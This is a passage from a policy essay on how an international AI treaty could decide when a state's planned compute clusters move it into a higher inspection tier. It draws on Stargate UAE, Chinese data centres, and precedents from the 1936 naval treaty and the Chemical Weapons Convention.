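People who think one missed cluster could lead to a catastrophe will set *B* so high that almost any chance of completion is enough to justify moving a state up. But the same reasoning would justify inspecting every state that might build a cluster, which is close to what the MIRI draft does, and there would then be little point in having tiers. A more moderate estimate of *B* has to account for the chance that the state would use the cluster lawfully even without inspectors.

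### What a state loses by moving up too early

The resident inspectors and training approvals in the opening example would apply at once to the chips the state already runs. The government would have to hire people who understand both the treaty and the hardware. Reporting alone takes time, and American companies complained about this when the Commerce Department proposed quarterly notices.

Inspections could also expose secrets, such as how a company arranges its chips, who its customers are and where a future site will stand. A government with hostile neighbours may share Iran's worry about revealing the location of future sites.

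Lost investment is the most awkward consequence of moving a state up early, because it changes the odds that the cluster will be built, which the rule is supposed to measure. If moving up makes building in one country slower or more expensive, a developer that has applied in several countries can build in another, and the treaty will have helped to cause the cancellation that makes the move premature. The first country would then face inspections without having a cluster. Neighbours and chip suppliers may also treat it as an aspiring AI power, although it had only a foreign company's plan to build there.

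*A* falls mostly on the state that moves up and *B* mostly on everyone else, so governments can agree on how likely a cluster is to be completed and still disagree about what to do. Negotiators would find it easier to agree in advance on which event triggers a move than to argue over the odds for each site.

A defender of early triggers could reply that these burdens come from the heavy duties, not from acting early. If a planned cluster only required a state to file notices and prepare for inspections, *A* might fall from 1 to 0.2. With *B* still at 4, the required chance of the cluster being built would drop from 20% to about 5%, so a project with a 10% chance would qualify.

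The reply is mostly right, but lighter duties also prevent less harm. If notices and preparations avoided only half the harm of missed graduation, the required chance would be 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 9%, and the 10% project would barely qualify. Some harms of moving a state up also don't shrink when the duties are lighter. A notice can reveal a site's location as fully as an inspection, and investors may react to the state's new tier without checking which duties come with it.

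## Which states would the trigger misjudge even when the cluster is real?

Even if every planned cluster opened on time and at full size, a trigger based on committed compute would put some states in the wrong tier. It would move up some states whose chips mainly serve customers or are controlled by foreign companies, and fail to move up some states that rent chips abroad or build on models that others have published.

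### Does a cluster count for its host or its operator?

A cluster's *host state* is the state where it is located, and its *operator state* is the state whose company or government controls its use. These are usually the same, but American companies now build abroad on a large scale, especially in the Gulf.

The best current example is Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such project outside the United States. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion and reports that the first 200 MW was due to start up in 2026. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 200 MW would support 170,000 to 235,000 H100-equivalents, depending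 on whether the 200 MW includes cooling. That would take the United Arab Emirates past the 100,000 threshold in the opening example.

The operator is less clear. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project, and OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. The United States has leverage because it supplies the chips. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

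In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its export rules for the UAE. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips, and neither do American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm summary, notes that Washington approves Emirati companies one by one rather than the country as a whole. For the exempt buyers, an export licence can no longer serve as an early sign of a new cluster.

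Under the approval, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 10 April 2027 or lose their access, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* instead has the approval expiring on 6 April unless the Bureau gives notice.) G42 plans to make that change, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026). If a treaty judged control by a company's nationality, the operator state would then change from the UAE to the United States even though the chips had not moved.

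| Count the cluster for | Effect of Stargate UAE | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The host | The UAE moves up | A state can keep its own total low by building abroad |
| The operator | The UAE moves up while G42 is Emirati, but not if G42 becomes American | A change in company papers can change a state's tier |
| Both | The UAE moves up, and the American total may rise too | One cluster can move two states up |

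Counting a cluster only toward the host state burdens a government that may have little say over what the chips do. It also lets a state with money and engineers stay in the lower tier by building in a neighbour's territory or in a country outside the treaty. Counting it only toward the operator's state ignores what the host can do in a crisis, such as cut off the power or seize the building. The operator's government also can't admit inspectors to a site in another country.

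Counting the cluster for both the host state and the operator's state is the least bad choice. Double counting would be a serious flaw in a treaty that capped the world's chips, because the national totals would exceed the number of chips that exist, but assigning tiers doesn't require adding up national totals. The burden falls on small hosts, and a treaty could reduce it by dividing the duties, so that the host gives inspectors access to the building while the operator reports what the chips run and seeks approval for training.

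### Chips that serve customers

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. That would mostly use compute for inference, not training. So the UAE could pass the threshold without training anything close to the best models, as could a state whose supercomputers forecast the weather.

An early trigger makes this error more likely, because builders clear land long before anyone can see what a building is for. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, work began on three zones at once in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Satellite images later showed that one zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others. Cottier and Bye conclude that this zone is unlikely to house powerful AI chips (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*,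 2026). An inspectorate relying on images in 2023 would have had to count all three zones or none.

Negotiators might want to give less weight to chips that serve customers. If each counted as a quarter of a chip, a state with 300,000 H100-equivalents at such sites would count as having 75,000 and stay in the lower tier. But its companies could switch the same chips to training. At 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five days and 10^27 in seven weeks. A site built only for inference may have slower links between its machines, which would lengthen these times, though probably not to the nine months that a response took in the earlier example.

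The discount is therefore safe only if someone keeps checking what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They hope to do this eventually with tamper-resistant features on the chips, but at first inspectors would need continuous physical access. A state could earn the discount only by accepting much of the oversight that the discount was meant to spare it. Even inspectors on site would struggle to tell post-training from inference.

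Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think such problems are a reason to reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can do legal work and then plan a cyberattack, and inspectors who count equipment would not see the difference. They add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or engineering talent. They also expect China to cheat while American courts make the United States comply. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny rivals chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing.

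Dodge and Hochberg are right that a count of chips doesn't reveal what a state uses them for. But a graduation rule requires less information than a ban on a particular use. It has to identify the states that could carry out dangerous training, and if any large stock of chips can be used for that, there is good reason to count every large stock. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing who has the chips, and they concede that buyers evade today's export controls, for instance by misstating where servers are going.

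Their objection is stronger on verification. A supplier doesn't need the buyer's cooperation to refuse a sale, but an accurate count of the chips inside China needs China's cooperation. The objection about models also still holds, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without adding chips.

### States that gain capability without building

Some states would get more capable without doing anything that the trigger measures, most simply by renting compute. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. If the treaty assigns clusters to the host state, those chips would count towards the total of whichever country the data centre is in.

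Counting leased chips toward the operator's state would solve this in principle, since the customer controls what the chips do during the lease, but the cloud company would have to know who its customer is and report it. Leases also start and end quickly. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in under a month, so a state could rise above the threshold and fall below it again before the treaty's members had met to discuss it.

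A state can also do more training with chips it already has. Suppose it has 90,000 chips, just under the threshold, and its companies use 15% of them for training. If they raise that share to 90%, the state has six times as much computing power for training, with no new orders or construction for suppliers or building inspectors to report.

Spreading chips over many small sites has a similar effect if the treaty ignores small sites. Twenty sites with 9,000 H100-equivalents each add up to 180,000, but the state would declare none of them if it only had to declare sites above 10,000. Small sites are also hard to find from space. A treaty that counts all of a state's chips together avoids the problem with the site threshold but still needs records of small purchases.

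Separate sites can also share one training run, as Microsoft's Fairwater network allows. In China, a research network connecting 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on Introl's company blog. This claim doesn't establish that anyone has trained a leading model that way.

States may also have innocent reasons to disperse their chips. After Iran attacked the Gulf states in 2026, Emirati officials began revising the plan for the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus. Sources told Reuters that the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground, though G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

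Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are even harder to fit into a system of tiers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, every state with enough chips to run it gained a model about as good as the best that closed developers had offered the public two months earlier. No state needed a new cluster for this, and states' positions relative to their neighbours may not have changed. Chips still determine how many copies a state can run, which is one reason Egan thinks computing power will remain important even as models spread.

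### How better algorithms shrink the cluster

Egan estimates that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A threshold meant to track a fixed capability would have to fall at about the same rate.

If a treaty were instead meant to monitor the states closest to the leaders, its threshold would have to rise as the leaders built larger clusters. The computing power of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The table shows what would happen to a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents if these trends continued.

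| Years after signing | Same capability, threefold a year | Same capability, halving every 8 months | Same share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 35,000 | 330,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 12,500 | 1.1 million |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 3.5 million |

After two years, the thresholds under the two approaches differ by a factor of about 100. Which approach is right depends on what the upper tier is for. If members fear a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, even though other countries have far better models by then. Within two years it would fall to the size of cluster that a state has a fair chance of hiding. If members mainly fear that one country will develop superintelligence before anyone can stop it, the threshold can rise with the leaders.

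Both efficiency estimates describe how few resources a developer needs to repeat what others have already done. Egan points out that following takes far fewer resources than going first. A follower can copy published designs and weights, or use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Developers who want to go beyond the best existing models still need more computing power each time. Chip counts are therefore a better guide to who might lead than to who might follow closely.

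### China as a test

China is the hardest case for this kind of trigger because its models are much closer to American models than its data centres are to American data centres.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many H100-equivalents. Huawei is further behind in the total computing power it produces, at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

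In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results and looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched that score.

| Comparison | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large site | Horinger, 81,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 2, about 1.1 million | China has 7% |
| Computing power of chips produced | Huawei | Nvidia | China has about 4% |
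| Best open-weight model against best public closed model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 points | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 points | China is 93 days behind |

Better algorithms explain little of the difference between these gaps. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer 93 days behind needs only about a quarter less computation than the leader used. Making up a 14-fold shortage of computation this way would take about 2.4 years.

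A single data center can be a poor measure of a country's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a national total of around two million, nearly twice that of Colossus 2. The Horinger data center had used only 11% of the 910C chips sold by Huawei, whose main AI chip at the time was the 910C.

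Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site. Cottier and Bye name two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW site with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At Horinger's power use per chip, a full gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents.

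Moonshot also may not have trained Kimi on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Chinese companies rent some of those Western chips in other countries. Distillation may also account for part of Kimi's capability. Egan reports a widespread belief that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released about four months after OpenAI's comparable o1, drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly through distillation.

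The three-month lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka cautions that the true gap may be wider, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

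The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, and so about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon has access to far more computing power than Moonshot. The quality of a published model depends partly on what its developer chose to build and give away.

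The comparison does give some evidence that compute matters. The country with more of it also has the best models, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem is the ban on advanced chips, not money. A benchmark score also measures only what one copy of a model can do. Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's computing power, so it could run about 14 times as many copies. Two countries are too few to establish how closely capability tracks compute in general, but they do show that a state whose largest cluster is a small fraction of the size of the leader's can be only months behind.

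China's tier would depend on whether the treaty counted chips at the largest single site or across the whole country. With a single-site threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the Horinger campus alone would have left China in the lower tier in November 2026, though the estimate is uncertain enough that China could have been just above the threshold. Epoch AI expected the campus to reach 104,000 in December. If the treaty counted all the chips in the country, China would have been about 20 times over the threshold a year earlier.

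Whether a state passes the threshold also depends on whether the trigger counts chips or H100-equivalents. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each 950DT is worth about half an H100, so the planned cluster would pass a threshold of 100,000 chips but amount to only roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents.

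A treaty could catch close followers with a second test, which might move a state to the higher tier if its developers had released a model that matched the best public model of six months earlier. China would qualify on Raschka's figures, even if inspectors had found few chips there. But this test would apply only once the model existed, and a developer could avoid it by keeping its best models private.

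## How could duties be matched to the stage a project has reached?

A treaty could add duties one at a time as a project advances, rather than moving a state to the higher tier at the first announcement or waiting until the chips are running. The early duties would apply only to the new site. The state would stay in the lower tier during construction and move up shortly before the new cluster put the state over the threshold.

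The table gives one possible sequence. It is an illustration, not anyone's proposal.

| Stage | What the state owes | What other members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: a company announces a site or applies for land or power | A short notice of the region, size and expected date, renewed every year | Ask questions |
| Commitment: ground-breaking or the chip order, whichever comes first | Design information, the chips' destination and access to the building site | Agree on access and install equipment |
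| Delivery | A count of the chips as they arrive | Compare the count with suppliers' records |
| Before power-on | All upper-tier duties, at every large site in the state | Inspect, and approve the biggest training runs |

Most AI proposals with stages use them to phase in an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, leaves trial audits of data centres to the fifth phase of setting up an international agency. The IAEA's Modified Code 3.1 is closer to the sequence above because it requires more detail as a plant moves from design to operation.

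A treaty could protect the nine-month response time against fast builders by not letting a cluster start operating until nine months after the state reports the commitment. A company that orders its chips nine months ahead, as xAI probably did for Colossus 1, would lose no time because it would be building during the wait.

At the commitment stage, inspectors could check the design on site, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists tools for this, including simple length measurements and equipment that can detect changes to a room or to nearby underground rooms. Baker and colleagues think similar checks could stop a company from building hidden rooms for undeclared chips. This is also the time to keep AI chips apart from other computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that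 inspectors can't judge what a site is doing from its power use if other power-hungry machines share the building.

### Warships announced before construction

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each warship but not the total size of a fleet, and it made governments disclose what they were going to build. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, had these rules for all but the smallest warships and auxiliary vessels:

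- In the first four months of each year, a government sent the others its building programme, with the number of ships in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun.
- At least four months before laying a keel, it sent the ship's full particulars, such as displacement, dimensions, speed and armament.
- It could not lay the keel until both documents had been with every other party for four months.

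An important change to a ship's design restarted the four-month wait. Governments also had to restate each year which ships from earlier programmes they still meant to start, and they could not start a ship that had never appeared in a programme. The wait expired without needing anyone's approval, so rivals couldn't use it to block a ship.

Duff Cooper, the British navy minister (First Lord of the Admiralty), called advance notification a new feature in a naval treaty and thought it would reduce suspicion and surprise between governments (Hansard, 1937). His bill to carry out the treaty required shipbuilders to give the Admiralty full details before they started a warship, and let officials enter shipyards.

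A four-month wait suits battleships, which take years to build. The same wait before ground-breaking at Colossus 1 would have lengthened the warning from four months to eight, still a month less than the response requires. For data centres, it makes more sense to set a minimum time between commitment and power-on.

The exchange worked between governments that took part. Germany and the Soviet Union joined through separate agreements with Britain in July 1937, and by April 1938 Britain had given Germany its 1938–39 programme (Hansard, 1938).

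But Japan had walked out of the conference when Britain and the United States refused it an equal navy, so it had no duty to share information. By February 1938 there were persistent reports that it was building ships above the treaty's limits, and a British MP asked about battleships of 43,000 tons, when the limit was 35,000. According to the foreign secretary's account in Hansard (1938), Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to show that the reports were false. Japan refused. The Press Association's *Details Refused* quotes a statement that a country with smaller armaments could not risk disclosing its plans. Japan also argued that exchanging information without limiting numbers would only make countries build more ships.

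Article 25 of the treaty let a party exceed the limits if an outsider "authorised, constructed or acquired" an oversized ship, so a decision to build was enough. But this was hard to prove. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull wrote in a telegram, Hull (1938), that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of such a ship. French diplomats said much the same, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. Japan had already laid down the battleship Yamato, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

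Hull thought Japan's refusal to give information was itself a threat to American security. After three months of talks under Article 25, the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons, higher than Britain wanted (Hansard, 1938). Germany accepted the same limit, then denounced its 1935 naval agreement with Britain in 1939.

The treaty thus gave its members useful notice of each other's ships but almost no notice of the ships that worried them most. Its trigger also required evidence that only Japan had. A staged AI rule could avoid this second problem by immediately imposing the next stage's duties on any member that withheld the information due at the current one, though this wouldn't help with a state outside the treaty.

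### Chemical plants that declare next year's output

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that advance reporting can become routine. It sorts chemicals into schedules by risk. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, and Schedules 2 and 3 cover those with more commercial uses. Each year, governments must declare the activities they expect at certain plants in the next calendar year. These declarations are due 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3.

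Under Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant's duties grow with the quantity of the chemical. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the convention, requires a declaration if a plant expects to make, process or consume more than 1 kg of a chemical in the strictest category, 2A*. Above 10 kg, the site is also subject to inspection, according to the UK government (2016). A forecast is enough to trigger either duty, even if the plant has not yet handled any of the chemical. For Schedule 3, the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes of production (acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*).

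Forecasts are often wrong. The UK government (2025) tells companies that forecasting the year ahead may be extremely difficult, and that they can file an extra declaration if their activity turns out substantially different from the forecast. An AI treaty would need the same option.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. Its *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) lists 38 states that met the Schedule 2 and 3 deadline for 2026, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Iran. Three of the 38 filed only to say that they expected nothing declarable. For Schedule 1, 21 of the 24 states with declared facilities filed on time (OPCW, 2025). Rival governments will evidently exchange industrial forecasts every year, though filing on time doesn't show that the forecasts are complete.

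The convention's timetable would be too slow for data centres. If states declared each 1 November only the clusters they expected to switch on in the next calendar year, other members would get two months' notice of a cluster starting on 1 January and fourteen months' notice of one starting at the end of December. They would get at least nine months' notice only of clusters starting in August or later. The staged rule therefore ties its reports to events in the project, and uses the yearly renewal only to remove abandoned plans.

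### A campus that runs out of money

Karsia, a fictional state, has 15,000 H100-equivalents running. The upper tier again starts at 100,000. A company announces a campus with 1 GW of IT power, enough for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents with chips like those at Colossus 2. The first hall will hold 120,000 and should start up in month 24. In month 22, with 40,000 chips delivered, the company's lender withdraws and the project stops.

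| Month | Event | Announcement trigger | Power-on trigger | Staged rule | Months to planned start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company announces campus | Upper tier | Lower tier | Lower tier; notice of the plan | 24 |
| 9 | Land clearing starts | Upper tier | Lower tier | Lower tier; design information and site visits | 15 |
| 15 | Company orders 120,000 chips | Upper tier | Lower tier | Lower tier; state reports the order | 9 |
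| 21 | First 40,000 chips arrive | Upper tier | Lower tier | Lower tier; inspectors count the chips | 3 |
| 22 | Lender withdraws | Upper tier until members reverse it | Lower tier | Lower tier; inspectors keep track of the 40,000 | Start-up cancelled |

Under the announcement trigger, Karsia spends at least 22 months in the upper tier because of a cluster that never runs. If inspectors take nine months to arrive, they are resident in its existing data centres from then on. The power-on trigger and the staged rule both keep Karsia in the right tier, but other members know less under the power-on trigger, because nobody has to report the 40,000 chips sitting in crates. The company could sell them to a buyer in another country unnoticed.

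The difference would have been much larger if the lender had stayed. With a power-on trigger, members would start their nine-month response in month 24 and finish in month 33. They could have read about the campus two years earlier, but the treaty would have given them no right to prepare. The first hall, working in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its top speed, could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months, well before the inspectors arrived.

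Under the staged rule, members have 24 months' notice of the plan and 15 months between ground-breaking and start-up. They could begin preparing in month 9 and be ready by month 18, or wait until month 15 and be ready just in time for start-up. Waiting saves money if the project fails early, but it leaves no margin for delay. Here the project's money runs out so late that the inspectorate wastes most of its preparations either way. This cost of the staged rule falls mainly on the treaty's budget, not on Karsia.

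If Karsia later installed the 40,000 chips, it would have 55,000 and stay in the lower tier. If another company took over the site, Karsia would file a revised notice. Changing to a much larger design would restart the nine-month wait, as redesigning a warship did under the naval treaty.

### How states and companies might respond

Companies would have less reason to keep plans secret than under an announcement trigger, because a notice would no longer bring inspectors into running data centres. The treaty could also forbid members to start a cluster they had not declared, as the naval treaty barred unlisted ships. Such a ban would have little effect on a state that made its own chips and was prepared to cheat.

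If notices are easy to file, governments may be tempted to over-report. They might list ten sites to keep their options open, or to look like AI powers, and build only one. Under the staged rule a notice doesn't change a state's tier, so the state would get any upper-tier privileges, such as a seat on a council, only once it had the chips. Over-reporting could still bring a government publicity, and inspectors would have to read all ten notices.

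A state would gain little by splitting a cluster among small sites if the treaty counted its national total. Scher and colleagues propose a cluster limit and would also forbid states to break up or reassign chips to evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip into a monitored site, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. Counting chips at delivery provides part of this tracking, as long as small shipments are counted too. Chips that a state hid before it joined would remain a problem.

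The staged rule does less to deter states from stopping just below the threshold, because the last step still adds the heaviest duties. The naval treaty addressed a similar problem by barring new battleships of between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, to stop governments from building oversized cruisers and calling them small battleships. An AI treaty could require regular chip counts from every state with between 80,000 and 100,000 chips, though it could hardly forbid states to own that many. A state would then have to accept some oversight before it got close to the threshold. It could still stop at 99,000 chips, and better algorithms would make those chips more capable every year.

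The naval treaty is a good model for rules on data centres built abroad. Its limits applied to ships built by a member, for a member or within a member's territory, and a member that built a warship for a non-member had to report the contract promptly. If both the host state and the operator's home state had to report a data centre, a company from a member state could not avoid notice by building in a country outside the treaty. A data centre built by a non-member's company in a non-member's territory would still go unreported, unless its chips came from a member.

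The hardest response to prevent is a rush to build before the rule applies. The naval treaty waived the waiting period for ships that a government started in the treaty's first four months, provided it had already authorised them or included them in its first programme, and sent the particulars within a month. xAI built Colossus 1 in about four months, so the same waiver could let a company finish an entire cluster. An AI treaty should instead place each existing project at the stage it has reached on the day the treaty takes effect.

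Even that would not cover the months or years of negotiation beforehand. Finke expects developers to prepare for a burst of activity if they know when a pause will end, and a known starting date would have a similar effect. Phasing in the rules could make this worse. Scher and colleagues consider having states declare and centralise their sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but warn that the delay would give states more chances to hide chips.

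### Is the heaviest duty still too late?

A critic could object that the staged rule delays the hardest demand until the state is best placed to refuse it. By the time full inspections are due, the building is finished, the chips are installed, and the company has spent billions. The government may then prefer breaking the treaty to leaving the cluster idle.

Members can reduce this risk by making each stage a condition of the next. If suppliers ship chips only after inspectors have checked the design, Karsia has to decide while its hall is still empty whether to cooperate. If it refused in month 9, 15 months before the planned start-up, the company would get no chips in month 21. Members could also settle the terms of full inspection at the commitment stage, leaving only the inspectors' arrival for the end.

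This reply works for states that import their chips. A state with its own chip industry could refuse at any stage and keep building. Other members would then be in much the same position as the three governments that questioned Japan in 1938. The members would know earlier that something was wrong, but would have to respond with sanctions, threats or more computing power of their own.

### Can a government afford to reveal its plans early?

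Japan's argument for secrecy poses a problem for a tiered treaty, because the early notices would come from lower-tier states, which have the least computing power. Companies have a related worry, because a notice could reveal to competitors the location and size of their planned expansion.

The naval treaty kept notices confidential until the government that supplied them chose to publish, and it asked for little detail at first. An AI notice could give only a region and a rough size. The exact address could wait until ground-breaking, when satellites would probably reveal a large site anyway. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from sensitive military bases, where *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspections might leak secrets. Baker and colleagues add that a state may trust third-party inspectors more than a rival's, though a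 third party would lack a major power's intelligence services.

None of this reassures a state whose main rival is outside the treaty. Japan was reporting nothing about its warships, so the Soviet Union agreed to report its own only after Britain exempted Soviet ships built and kept in the Far East. A state in a similar position might ask to exempt its military data centres. That would be more dangerous than the warship exemption, because the state could secretly train a model at an exempt site and send copies anywhere in the world without moving the cluster.
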